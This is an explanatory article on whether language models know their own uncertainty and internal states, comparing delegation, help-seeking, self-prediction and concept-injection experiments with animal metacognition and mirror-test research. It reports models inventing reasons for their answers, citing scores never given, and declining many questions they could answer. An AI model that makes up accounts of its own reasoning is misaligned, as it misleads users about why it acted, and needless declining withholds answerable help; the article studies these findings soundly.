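The models' explanations were no more reliable. Claude Opus 4.1's explanations sometimes cited its score on the 50 earlier questions to justify its decision, although the prompt had not given that score. The cited score was 22% in one explanation, 64% in another and 36% in a third.

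### Checking the game against the animal controls

One advantage of the Delegate Game over the animal experiments is that an experimenter can give a model the same question with and without the option to delegate, and the model won't remember the first attempt, whereas an animal might learn from it. But the comparison between the two attempts is imperfect, because the models' answers differed from baseline on nearly 30% of the questions they chose to answer.

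| Rival explanation | How the game deals with it | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental cues | Removes the influence of measured signs of difficulty | Signs that nobody measured |
| Learning from reward | Gives no feedback on the model's answers | Earlier training about which topics the model is good at |
| Cues from the model's own behaviour | Asks most models for an immediate choice | Models that reason in writing can read their own doubts |
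| Response competition | Asks for the decision separately, in one variant | Some of the effect in the main game |

Ackerman's controls for environmental cues are statistical, whereas Hampton's monkeys faced trials that looked the same until the monkeys had chosen. Ackerman acknowledges that the controls may have missed some surface cues. Still, the delegation game worked better than simpler methods. When Ackerman asked models to rate their confidence, the ratings followed surface difficulty more closely than the models' delegation decisions did. When models could pass on a question but had no teammate, their decisions were also more closely related to how well they expected people to do.

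Response competition is a serious problem in the main multiple-choice game, because the model chooses between four answer letters and a fifth letter for delegating. Suppose the model picks the strongest letter, the four answers share a strength of 100, and the fifth letter always has a strength of 40. If the answers have strengths of 70, 10, 10 and 10, the model answers. If they have strengths of 35, 25, 20 and 20, it delegates. The model would then delegate when the entropy across its answers was high, without monitoring anything.

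To test this, Ackerman gave some of the more successful models a version in which they first decided only whether to answer or delegate. If they chose to answer, they saw the question again and answered it. Their decisions still generally correlated with baseline entropy, though less strongly. Response competition may therefore explain part of the original effect, but the awkward instructions may also have confused the models.

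This control is weaker than Hampton's because his monkeys decided before the test pictures appeared, while the models saw the question and its options first. A model could therefore have compared the options before deciding. But the options and delegation were no longer alternatives for the same next word, so some part of the network had to use the weakness of the candidate answers to decide whether to delegate.

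### The Second Chance Game

Ackerman's second game tests whether a model can tell what it would answer, which it might be unable to do even if it can tell that it is unsure. The model sees a question from the baseline test, but not its earlier answer. The prompt says that the earlier answer was wrong, whether or not it was, and asks for a different one. To succeed, the model has to work out what it would have said and avoid it.

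A model may also give a different answer just because the prompt has changed. For comparison, Ackerman used a neutral prompt saying that the response had been lost in transmission and asking the model to choose again. The score is

(change rate in the game − change rate with the neutral prompt) ÷ (100% − change rate with the neutral prompt)

A model that changes 20% of its answers under the neutral prompt and 44% in the game scores 0.30, because its rate rose by 24 of a possible 80 percentage points. A model that always avoided its earlier answer would score 1. Many of the newer models scored above zero, but even the best changed their answers only about half as often as they should have.

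Ackerman considered three other explanations for why a model might change more answers. Each predicts something that self-modelling, the ability to work out one's own response, does not.

- Choosing at random would make the model no better than chance on questions it had first got wrong. Every model with a raised change rate did better than that.
- Choosing an implausible option would make the model avoid its original second choice. Most models chose it more often than chance.
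- Adding random noise to the decision would raise the entropy of the answers. This did happen in several models, including Grok 3 and Qwen 3.

OpenAI's GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini changed more answers on both multiple-choice sets in a way that none of these strategies explains. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, with its reasoning turned off, did so only on the science questions. *Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs* reports that when GPT-4.1 changed an answer to a factual question, it picked its original second choice 71% of the time, and GPT-4o did so 73% of the time. Picking at random among the three remaining options would give 33%.

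Another result suggests a simpler mechanism. In every model Ackerman analysed, answers were more likely to change if the model had been unsure of them at baseline. The word "incorrect" may merely weaken whichever answer is leading, so that the model switches to its second choice only when the lead was small. A model that could work out its earlier answer should instead be most reliable at changing the answers it was sure of, because those should be the easiest to work out. A model that merely weakens its leading answer would be using information about its own state, but it wouldn't need to predict what it would say. A different model that favours the same answers could also succeed, so the game doesn't establish privileged access.

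### Newer models

*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) tested 28 models released since May 2024 on a different kind of ignorance. In a text game, characters walk in and out of a room and move objects between containers. At the end, the player may have to name what is in a container. If the player left the room while others stayed behind, the contents may have changed, so the player should give up half a point to ask a teammate. If the player was there for the last change, it should pass. A player that always made the same choice would be right half the time.

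When models had to act without first reasoning in writing, none did notably better than chance at judging their own ignorance, but some recent models matched human players at judging when their teammate's information was out of date. When models could reason in writing, several recent ones also matched human players at judging their own ignorance.

A model that fails this game could still have a private signal that it does not remember a fact. Anyone who reads the story can tell who left the room, and therefore when the player might be ignorant. The game thus tests whether a model applies to itself an inference it can make about others.

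The newest test of this kind looks at whether models ask for help when it is worth the cost. You, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering*, gave seven open models 2,291 multiple-choice questions. A model could answer, or consult an expert whose accuracy and price the prompt stated. A correct answer earned one point, whoever gave it. The researchers measured the model's confidence separately, in forced trials, so they could work out when asking made sense:

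confidence < expert's accuracy − cost of asking

If the expert is right 80% of the time and asking costs 0.1 points, a model should ask when its confidence is below 70%.

All seven models asked for help more often on questions where their confidence on forced trials was lower. With no penalty for waiting, they asked on 38 to 98% of trials in the tenth of questions with the lowest confidence and on 0 to 52% in the tenth with the highest. But the expert's stated accuracy had little effect on how often they asked. Raising it from 60% to 95%, when help carried no penalty, should have increased requests for help by 42 to 72 percentage points. The actual changes ranged from a fall of 4 points to a rise of 6.

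The researchers then set the penalty for waiting at 1.5 points, which made asking the expert pointless. Even a correct answer from the expert scored at most −0.5, while a wrong answer from the model itself scored 0. The seven models still asked on 21 to 94% of trials. In a wider group of 46 models, which included OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol, 16 asked on clearly more than half of the questions at this penalty. Capuchins did something similar when they bent down to look into transparent tubes whose contents they could already see.

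These mistakes are weak evidence about self-knowledge, because a model can know that it is unsure and still misjudge whether answering or opting out would score better. A study by You and colleagues gave the seven models arithmetic versions of the choice that stated the model's own accuracy. The models picked the better action only 59 to 69% of the time, compared with 83 to 99.7% when the prompt also gave the expected score of each action. All seven ran with their reasoning turned off, which probably made the arithmetic harder.

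The test also does not rule out response competition. The language model replied with a digit from 1 to 4 to answer or 5 to ask, and the researchers counted it as asking when 5 was more probable than any of the answers. The simulated animal in Smith's 2008 model, which has no self-monitoring, declines by the same rule. Response competition therefore predicts the link between low confidence and asking.

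### What makes a model decline

Researchers can examine and alter a language model's internal activity much more easily than a monkey's. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,000 questions with four options each, then repeated the questions with a fifth option to decline.

GPT-4o got 63.7% of the questions right when it had to answer them all. When it was allowed to decline, it declined 56.6% and got 69.1% of the rest right. If it was about as accurate on the rest when forced to answer, it would have got roughly 60% of the declined questions right too. Its accuracy was therefore only modestly higher on the questions it chose to answer, and it declined more than 300 that it could have answered correctly. The prompt encouraged declining, with a warning that some questions might have no correct answer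 and that it was "better to be safe than sorry".

GPT-4o's confidence on forced trials predicted which questions it would decline. The effect was about ten times as large as the effect of the question's difficulty, its wording or topic, or how easily relevant information could be retrieved. The researchers measured difficulty by how often GPT-4o got a question right over 20 runs with the options in different orders. This analysis resembles comparing an animal's chosen and forced trials within one level of difficulty, and it makes it unlikely that GPT-4o was declining questions out of a general habit of avoiding those that looked hard.

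To test whether a model's confidence affects how often it declines to answer, Kumaran and colleagues altered the internal activity of Gemma 3, an open Google model. They computed the difference between its activity on high-confidence and low-confidence questions, then added that difference to the network as it processed new questions, a technique called activation steering. Without steering, the model declined 28.2% of questions. Steering toward low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and steering toward high confidence lowered it to 7.0%.

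Adding this pattern is like changing the strength of a monkey's memory while leaving the screen the same, except that the pattern may also have pushed the model directly toward or away from declining. This is because the researchers chose the high-confidence and low-confidence questions by how far the probability of the best answer exceeded the probability of declining. The test would be more convincing if they built the pattern from forced trials, in which the model had not been shown the option to decline.

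Other evidence suggests that declining depends on more than the strength of the answers. The researchers also asked each model to rate its confidence in an answer it had already given. These ratings predicted correctness less well than the token probabilities did, but in all four models they helped predict declining even after the researchers took the probabilities into account. In Gemma 3, activity just before the answer contained information about both kinds of confidence. Beyond these, no information about correctness in that activity helped predict declining, so the model seems to decline based on its confidence, without separate access to whether it is right.

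*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence (2026)* examines whether a model works out its stated confidence only when someone asks for it, or stores it while answering. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors (2026)* cites evidence for storage, which is that a signal at the line break after the answer affects the confidence the model later reports. It also explains that if a model always gives its most probable answer, that answer will always rank highest by probability, so the model needs a partly independent check to detect a mistake.

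*Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) asked a model about thousands of sports players, films, cities and songs to find out which it knew. It found internal features that respond to known names and others that respond to unknown ones.

Familiarity may be the closest thing in a language model to Hampton's bare signal that some memory is present. But an observer can easily predict it, because models usually know famous names. Familiarity can also mislead a model, which may recognise a footballer's name without knowing where he was born. People make a similar mistake when they expect to remember large print because it is easy to read.

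Models that reason in writing can also use what they have just written as a source of information. In *Nudgeability*, Saxena and Upadhyay (2026) stopped models at the end of their reasoning and inserted either "I feel confident in my answer" or "I do not feel confident in my answer". The models then continued and either answered or called a tool for help. Across nine open models and two sets of questions, the models typically asked for help about 21 percentage points more often after the sentence expressing doubt than after the one expressing confidence. The difference was 53 to 70 points for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M3, which are larger.

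The extra requests for help were poorly targeted. Typically, only 42% of the changed decisions were improvements, in which the model switched to asking for help on a problem it failed alone or stopped asking on one it could solve. Random changes would have produced a share only about two percentage points lower. Without an inserted sentence, the models typically asked for help 5.6 percentage points more often on problems they failed alone than on problems they could solve.

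When a reasoning model writes that it is unsure, anyone reading the text can use that doubt to predict whether it will decline the question, just as an observer can use the dolphin's wavering or a monkey's slow response. If the model declines the questions it would have gotten wrong, researchers should therefore check whether someone reading its reasoning could have predicted which ones it would decline. The written doubt may have come from a private signal, but the decision to decline doesn't show that it did.

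### Why a guessing rate does not measure self-knowledge

Developers and journalists often compare models by how frequently they guess. *AA-Omniscience (2025)* introduced a test of factual knowledge that penalises wrong answers, because most tests reward guessing. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* gives the formula for what the firm calls the hallucination rate:

wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions declined)

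A model with no self-knowledge could reach 0% by declining every question, so a low rate is not enough to show that a model is good at knowing what it doesn't know.

Suppose models X and Y each know the answers to 50 of 100 questions and always guess wrong on the others. X declines half of the questions it can answer and half of those it can't. Y declines only 25 questions, all from the 50 it can't answer. A third model, Z, knows 25 answers and declines 50 of the 75 questions it can't answer.

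| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| Wrong answers | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Questions declined | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| Guessing rate | 33% | 50% | 33% |
| Accuracy on questions it chose to answer | 50% | 67% | 50% |
| Accuracy when forced to answer everything | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Chosen-forced advantage | 0 points | 17 points | 25 points |

X has a better guessing rate than Y, although X declines at random and Y never declines a question it can answer correctly. Reporting accuracy as well would not solve this problem, because X and Z have the same numbers of right, wrong and declined answers. Only forced trials show that X declined 25 questions it would have answered correctly and that Z declined no such questions.

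A testing firm could get this information by asking the questions again and requiring the model to answer them all. It would also need to compare the model's accuracy on chosen and forced answers within each topic, since a model that declined every question about its weakest subject would also be more accurate when it chose to answer than when it was forced to.

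## Privileged access: whether a model knows more about itself than an observer could

Forced trials can show that a model declines the questions it would have got wrong, but not whether someone else could have picked out the same questions. To find out whether the model has a private cue, researchers can make it compete with an observer. Both try to predict something about the model from the same outside evidence, and the researchers compare how often they are right:

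self-prediction advantage = model's accuracy about itself − observer's accuracy about the model

The result depends heavily on which observer the model is compared with. Suppose a model correctly predicts 60% of its own answers and a model from another company predicts 45% of them. The first model may have private information, or the second may find the first model's habits hard to learn. A fairer observer would be a near-copy, trained on the same data from a different random starting point. If the near-copy also gets 60%, habits that the two models share are enough to explain the score. The easiest observer to beat should be a simple classifier that sees only the words of the question, and a model that can't beat it has given no evidence of privileged access.

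### Models that predict their own answers

In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues ran the first large test of this kind. They asked models about answers the models had not given. For example, they asked a model what the second character of its response would be if it were asked to complete "Near the summits of Mount". If the model would have continued with "Fuji", the correct reply is "u". Asking for the whole answer would have been too easy, because a model could ignore the words "suppose you were asked" and complete the sentence. The researchers did not let the models reason in writing before replying.

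Without special training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. The researchers therefore trained each model on examples of its own behaviour, and trained other models on the same number of examples of that model's behaviour. They then tested all the models on new sets of questions.

| Model making the prediction | Accuracy in predicting Llama 70B | Accuracy in predicting GPT-4o |
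|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.8% | 49.4% |

Although GPT-4o was the more capable model, it predicted Llama much less accurately than Llama predicted itself. More examples did not close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy levelled off at about 35% after 10,000. The older GPT-3.5 had an advantage of only 0.8 percentage points in predicting itself.

Binder and colleagues also changed a model's behaviour after it had learned to predict its own answers. They trained GPT-4o on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without giving it new examples of questions about itself. This training changed how it answered other prompts too. On prompts where its answers had changed, its predictions matched its new answers 35.4% of the time and its old ones 21.7%. A model that was only repeating what it had learned about itself earlier should have matched the old answers better.

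The researchers suggest that the models simulate themselves. The network may work out "Fuji" in its earlier layers and pick out the "u" in later ones. This would explain why models failed to predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, or the main character's name in a story. A network can't compute a whole review before producing its first word. Models also had no advantage in predicting whether they would change an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted its own behavior with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%.

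Self-simulation would be a modest form of self-knowledge. People can find out how they would answer a question by answering it silently, without examining how their minds work.

### A near-copy as the observer

A model may predict its own behavior better than any other model can, even without private information, because it is most similar to itself. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) controlled for this by testing 21 open models, including some that differed only in the random seed used for training.

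They tested grammar in both of the ways described earlier, by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to two sentences and by asking it which is better. The probabilities give the model's direct preference:

direct preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

where P is the probability of the sentence. For the question, the researchers measured how strongly the model favoured one reply over the other. If a model consults its own probabilities when someone asks, its replies should follow its own direct preferences more closely than those of a near-copy.

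The correlation between a model's replies and its own direct preferences never exceeded 0.25, and the replies matched the preferences of near-copies about as well. After the researchers accounted for how similar two models were, a model had no advantage in predicting itself. They found the same when models had to choose the next word, even in random strings of words, where there was no right answer to agree on.

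However, these questions were about English rather than the model itself. A model can pick the better sentence by applying what it has learned about grammar, and has no particular reason to use its own probabilities. The study shows that ordinary answers about language don't reveal privileged access, but a model might still have information about itself that it would use if asked differently.

Binder's experiment with changed behaviour answers part of the objection about similarity. GPT-4o was very similar before and after the extra training, but its predictions after training matched its new behaviour better than its old behaviour. However, the experiment lacked the fairest comparison, an observer given the same extra training. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reported that frontier models have privileged access to how they would behave, although success did not readily carry over from one model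 or task to another.

### A classifier as the observer

Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, tested whether models can report their activations, the numbers each layer of a network computes. They adapted neurofeedback, in which people watch a readout of their own brain activity and learn to control it. They chose a weighted sum of a model's activations and labelled sentences by whether the sum was high or low. They then put labelled examples in the prompt and asked the model to label a new sentence.

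Models learned to do this for some weighted sums of their activations. According to the survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), they did better with more examples and when the sum had a recognisable meaning. The effect of meaning is a reason to doubt that success shows self-knowledge. If the sum is high for sentences that describe unethical acts, a model can sort the sentences by ethics without knowing anything about its activations.

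Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, checked this with a simple classifier that received only the network's initial encoding of the words, before any layer had processed them. Given as many examples as the model, the classifier matched or exceeded the model's accuracy. The researchers also scrambled the ethical labels before using them to choose the weighted sum, so that the sum no longer followed the meaning of the sentences. The model's accuracy fell almost to the level of always choosing the more common label.

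The original success therefore doesn't show privileged access. The results with scrambled labels are weaker evidence that models lack it, because learning an arbitrary sum from a few examples may be difficult even for a system that can read its activations. Ji-An and colleagues also reported that models could control their activations on request, but Singh and colleagues point out that a model could do this by writing about a suitable subject.

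### Two definitions of introspection

Researchers disagree about whether introspection requires a model to know its own states better than an observer could. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, count a model's report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped cause the report. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, set a stricter standard, under which the model must get the information by a process more reliable than any a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. Without that limit on computation, an outsider could run an exact copy of the model and study it for as long as they liked.

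The two definitions differ on sampling temperature, a setting that controls how often the program picks improbable tokens. The program raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to total 100%. If two tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20% at a temperature of 1, they have about 94% and 6% at 0.5, and 67% and 33% at 2. High temperatures therefore produce stranger text.

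Comșa and Shanahan had Gemini, a Google model, write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether its own sampling temperature was high or low. At a low temperature, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals and reported a low temperature because the sentence was simple and factual. At a high temperature, it wrote about hordes stampeding "for love hidden in quivering scents" and reported a high temperature. The temperature affected the judgement through the sentence, so both reports were introspective by the lighter definition.

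Neither met the stricter definition, because anyone could have read the sentences and drawn the same conclusions. Song and colleagues compare this to a person who wakes up, reads a thermometer that someone else used on them, and says they have a fever. Hampton would call the sentences behavioural cues, like a monkey's hesitation.

Song and colleagues then told four models to write either a "factual" or a "crazy" sentence. The models nearly always reported a low temperature after a factual sentence and a high one after a crazy sentence, whatever the real setting. They were no better at judging their own temperature than that of other models, and no better than chance at either. Their reports were often inaccurate, and so did not meet even the lighter definition.

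The lighter definition still excludes some reports. Gemini also generated a description of how it had written a poem, which included reading the poem aloud several times. Comșa and Shanahan attribute this to imitation of human writers, since Gemini had no way to read anything aloud.

The stricter definition is more useful to anyone who hopes to learn from a model what they could not find out more easily themselves, but it may exclude too much. An outsider can find out how Llama would complete a sentence by giving it the sentence, which takes about as much computation as asking it to predict its completion. Read literally, the definition would rule out Binder's result, even though Song and colleagues cite it as evidence of privileged access.

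### Changing the model's internal state

In these tests, the prompt determines the model's internal state, so an observer who knows the prompt can try to work out the state from it. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, avoided this by changing the state directly and asking the model whether it noticed. He used activation steering, the technique with which Kumaran and colleagues changed how often Gemma declined questions. His method, which he calls concept injection, works as follows:

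1. The researcher gives the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and records the activations in one layer just before it replies. He does the same with many other words and subtracts their average. The remaining pattern represents bread.
2. He gives the model a different prompt and, while the network processes it, adds the bread pattern to the activations in that layer: new activations = old activations + strength × pattern.
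3. The prompt explains that a researcher can inject "thoughts" and that some trials are controls. It asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.
4. Another model checks whether the reply reports an injection, names the right concept, and reports the injection before mentioning the concept.

The order matters in the last step because steering makes a model write about the concept. If a model starts writing about bread and then reports noticing something odd, the report may be based only on the text it has already written.

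Claude Opus 4.1 met all these conditions on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. The standard Claude models gave no false reports in 100 trials without an injection, which is compatible with a true rate of false reports of up to about 3%. If half of all trials contain an injection, a model that reports a fifth of the injections and makes no false reports is right 60% of the time. An observer who sees only the prompt can't do better than 50% on average, so the model's small advantage can't come from the prompt.

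The model failed more often than it succeeded. It often didn't report weak injections, and strong ones made it ramble about the concept. After one injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Even successful replies included descriptions of what the injection felt like, which Lindsey had no way to check.

The control in Lindsey's experiment is in one way stronger than Hampton's trials with no picture to remember, because the monkeys could see that the picture was missing, whereas the text given to the model was the same with and without an injection. But monkeys forget things all the time, while models don't encounter injected concepts in ordinary use, so a model that can detect an injection may not be able to report the states that arise when it answers a question.

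In his next test, Lindsey showed the model a sentence and asked what word came to mind, but wrote the model's reply himself, using an unrelated word such as "bread". He then asked the model whether it had meant to say that, without asking about injections. The model usually called the word an accident. When Lindsey had injected the pattern for "bread" while the model was processing the earlier sentence, it more often said it had meant the word, and it sometimes made up a reason.

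Injecting the pattern for some other word did not have the same effect, and neither did injecting "bread" after the reply. The chat format labeled the reply as the model's own in every case, so that label can't explain the difference. The model seems to have compared the word with its earlier activations, which is good evidence of a private cue. The invented reasons show that it can use such a cue and still give a false explanation of its reply.

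### Do the reports reflect only a general disturbance?

An injection might make a model more likely to say yes to any question. Lindsey checked this by injecting concepts while asking unrelated questions to which the answer was no, and Claude Opus 4.1 did not say yes more often. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, got a different result with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The model seemed to detect strong injections in its first layer with 97% accuracy, but the same injections pushed it just as far toward yes on questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment.

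Hahami and colleagues then asked questions that a tendency to say yes would not help the model answer. They injected a concept into one of ten sentences and asked which one. The model chose correctly up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. When two sentences had injections of different strengths, it picked the stronger up to 83% of the time. It managed this only when the injection was in an early layer, where changing the activations may be much like changing the words. The model may therefore have picked the sentence that seemed oddest.

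Larger models also seem to detect that something is unusual without being able to identify it. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer for detection, Qwen reported an injection in 54% of its coherent replies, but it named the right concept in at most 14% at any layer. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 75% were "apple". When the researchers stopped the injection before the reply began, the model detected injections about as often, but it mentioned the concept much less for injections in later layers. This suggests that the model often named the concept because the injection was pushing it to talk about that concept.

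They also asked Qwen whether another model had received an injection. At many layers, Qwen answered yes about the other model as often as about itself, so its reports at those layers are poor evidence of self-knowledge. At other layers, it answered yes more often about itself. Even at those layers, under one setting, it claimed 29% of the time to feel as though it had hands.

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, think that models also have some access to the content of an injected concept. They injected concepts into a smaller Qwen model's earlier context. The model reported 0.3% of injections by default and 39.9% after reading a document arguing that AI introspection is possible. False reports rose by 0.6 percentage points. Its responses carried about 1 bit of information, out of a possible 3.2, about which of nine concepts had been injected. The researchers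 argue that general noise could not produce this information. Lederman and Mahowald reply that steering could have made the right concept more probable without the model recognising it.

Singh and colleagues tested the disturbance explanation more directly. In Lindsey's experiment, "someone altered my activations" and "my state is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials, so the team added trials without an injection in which the prompt told the model it was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often reported these as injections. Even when the models could choose between an injection, a prompt manipulation and no intervention, they couldn't reliably tell injections from prompt manipulations.

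These models were probably not detecting injections as such. But to pick the third choice, they only had to read the prompt, which openly told them that they were obsessed, so their failure may be partly due to confusion about the question. Also, a model that reports an unusual state caused by a prompt may be reporting that state correctly, even if it is wrong about the cause.

Research on the mechanism is also consistent with the model detecting a disturbance, but not with an injection simply pushing it toward "yes". In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced the mechanism in Gemma 3 27B. Some features in the network promote "no" as the default answer, and an injection activates other features that suppress them. If an injection worked only by pushing the network in a single "yes" direction, reversing it should stop the model from reporting it. But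 for 23% of the pairs of easily detected concepts they tested, the model reported an injection whichever concept's pattern they subtracted from the other's.

The base version of Gemma reported injections about 40% of the time whether or not there was one, so its reports did not distinguish the two cases. The post-trained version made no false reports but detected only 10.8% of injections at one injection strength. Removing the internal direction associated with refusing requests raised detection to 63.8% and false reports to 7.3%. Many of the model's denials therefore came from a bias against answering yes, much as capuchins may decline few tests because they tolerate risk.

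Whether detecting a disturbance counts as privileged access again depends on the observer. Someone who reads only the prompt can't detect an injection, so the model has an advantage over them. But Singh and colleagues note that a simple rule could report an alteration whenever the overall size of the activations passed a threshold. Someone with access to the activations could apply that rule with very little computation, and might detect more injections than the model does. The rule also wouldn't require the system to represent its own state. Carruthers similarly argued that a weak memory could make a monkey decline a test without the monkey thinking about its memory.

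## The mirror test and what passing it shows in animals

Self-knowledge also includes self-recognition, which means identifying a body, image or text as one's own. Psychologists usually test animals for it with a mirror. In 1970 the American psychologist Gordon Gallup published the mark test, which checks whether an animal uses a mirror to investigate a mark on its body that it cannot see directly. According to Bard, Todd and colleagues in *Self-awareness in human and chimpanzee infants*, the developmental psychologist Amsterdam independently published a similar test for human infants in 1972.

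### Gallup's chimpanzees

Many animals threaten or greet their reflection as if it were another animal. In his 1977 review *Self-Recognition in Primates*, Gallup explains that this is reasonable because an animal that has never seen its own face will see a stranger in the mirror. He wondered whether animals would recognize themselves if they had more time. To find out, he kept young wild-born chimpanzees in small cages for ten days, each alone in an otherwise empty room with a full-length mirror.

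At first the chimpanzees bobbed, called and made threats at the mirror. After two or three days they began using it to groom parts of their bodies they could not otherwise see, to pick food from between their teeth, and to watch themselves blow bubbles and make faces.

Gallup doubted that his impressions would convince anyone else, so he anaesthetised the chimpanzees and painted red dye on one eyebrow ridge and the top of the opposite ear. He had tried the dye on his own skin to make sure he could not feel or smell it. The chimpanzees woke up without a mirror, and he counted how often they touched the marked places. When he brought the mirror back, they touched those places over 25 times as often. Some then looked at their fingers or smelled them, although the dye had already dried.

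Gallup also marked several chimpanzees that had never seen a mirror. They ignored the dye and reacted to the reflection as if it were another chimpanzee, so seeing a red mark was not enough to make a chimpanzee touch its own face. The others must have learned something during their ten days with the mirror.

Macaques of three species failed the mirror test after up to three weeks with a mirror. Gallup later gave one crab-eating macaque more than 2,400 hours with a mirror over five months, and it also failed. Other researchers found that orangutans passed and baboons did not, even when they used raisins to try to teach one baboon.

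### From touching a mark to a concept of self

Gallup's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The chimpanzees touched the marks because they had seen them in the mirror.
2. They therefore took the reflection to be themselves.
3. An animal can't recognise itself unless it already has a sense of its own identity, so the chimpanzees had a concept of self.
4. An animal with a concept of self can be aware of itself. Monkeys may lack this awareness, since they fail the test.

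He found some support for the third step in chimpanzees raised in isolation. Earlier theorists had proposed that people form a concept of self by seeing themselves as others see them. If so, a chimpanzee that had never met another should lack a self-concept. Wild-born chimpanzees touched their marks 13.5 times as often as isolated ones. Gallup's group then housed two isolated chimpanzees together for three months, and both showed early signs of self-recognition, but a third that stayed alone did not. Gallup admitted, however, that isolation might simply have made the animals worse at learning.

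### The dispute over anaesthesia

Cecilia Heyes, who defended associative explanations of animal behaviour, questioned whether the mirror made chimpanzees touch their marks more. In every successful mark test, the researchers had counted touches first without the mirror and then with it. Heyes (1995), in *Self-recognition in primates*, suggests that the chimpanzees may have touched their faces more in the second period because the anaesthetic was wearing off. Chimpanzees appear to touch their faces more than monkeys do, which would also explain why monkeys fail.

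She pointed out that later studies had found much smaller effects than Gallup's. In a 1993 study by Daniel Povinelli and colleagues, 30 chimpanzees touched their marks an average of 2.5 times in half an hour without a mirror and 3.9 times with one. In another study, of 11 chimpanzees, the average fell slightly with the mirror, from 3.3 to 2.9.

Mitchell and Anderson (1998), in *Primate theory of mind is a Turing test*, object that the averages for all 30 chimpanzees in Povinelli's test mix two very different groups. The ten that passed touched their marks an average of 11.2 times with the mirror and 1.6 times without it. The overall averages therefore imply that the 20 that failed touched their own marks an average of about 0.25 times with the mirror and three times without it.

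Part of this contrast is unavoidable, because a chimpanzee had to touch its mark at the mirror to pass. But the counts are hard to reconcile with Heyes's explanation. If chimpanzees touch their faces more as they wake up, most of the 30 should have touched their marks more in the second period, yet 18 did not touch their marks at all. In the study of 11 chimpanzees, the only one that passed did so in all three of its tests, which is unlikely to be luck.

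Gallup and colleagues (1995) also said, in *Further Reflections on Self-Recognition in Primates*, that most of the touches came soon after the mirror's return, whereas recovery should be gradual. Heyes replied that nobody had published counts to support this, and that a mirror might excite an animal and make it do more of everything.

She proposed an experiment to settle the matter. Researchers would count touches to the marked eyebrow and ear and to the unmarked ones on the other side, with and without a mirror. The evidence for mirror use would be

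(marked − unmarked, with mirror) − (marked − unmarked, without mirror)

Suppose a chimpanzee touches the marked places 12 times and the unmarked places twice with the mirror, and touches each kind once without it. The mirror adds 11 touches to the marked places and one to the unmarked places, so the result is the difference, 10. If the chimpanzee were only waking up or excited, it might touch both kinds of place six times with the mirror and once without, and the result would be 0. The result would also be 0 if it could feel the dye and touched the marked places eight times and the unmarked places twice, both with and without the mirror. Heyes wanted cameras to record the tests with no observers present, so that nobody could cue the animals as people had cued Clever Hans.

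*Chimpanzees recognize themselves in mirrors*, a later study, reports data that contradict the central predictions of Heyes's account and confirm those of the self-recognition account. Heyes had expected researchers to eventually find good evidence that primates can use mirrors to inspect their bodies. She also objected that this would not show a concept of self, and that objection does not depend on anaesthesia.

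### Controls for the mark test

Each control in the mark test rules out a different way of passing or failing.

| What the researcher does | What it helps rule out |
|---|---|
| Removes or covers the mirror, or replaces it with a clear surface | The animal feels or smells the mark, or touches that place anyway |
| Applies a colourless "sham" mark in the same way | The animal responds to being handled or to the feel of the mark |
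| Compares marked places with similar unmarked ones | The animal is touching itself more in general |
| Marks a place the animal can see without a mirror | The animal fails because it does not care about marks |
| Shows the animal a companion with the same mark | The animal reacts to the mark on anyone |

Experiments on birds show why the mirror-free condition matters. In *Mirror-Induced Behavior in the Magpie (Pica pica)*, Prior, Schwarz and Güntürkün (2008) reported the first self-recognition outside mammals, in magpies marked with stickers. In *Mirror-Mark Tests Performed on Jackdaws Reveal Potential Methodological Problems*, Soler, Pérez-Contreras and Peralta-Sánchez (2014) repeated the experiment with jackdaws. The jackdaws went for the stickers about as often without a mirror as with one, so they could probably feel them. Researchers who build mirror tasks for AI agents have adopted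 the same control, for example in *MIRROR on the Wall* (Ziliotto, Beneduce and colleagues, 2026).

### Using a mirror without a concept of self

Even a chimpanzee that passes with every control in place may not recognise itself in Gallup's sense. In *Self-recognition in primates*, Heyes (1996) argues that an animal could use what it sees in a mirror to guide its hand without thinking about why this works. The only self-knowledge it would need is the ability to tell its own body apart from everything else. Similarly, people can learn to steer a cursor well with a computer mouse without thinking about how the two are connected.

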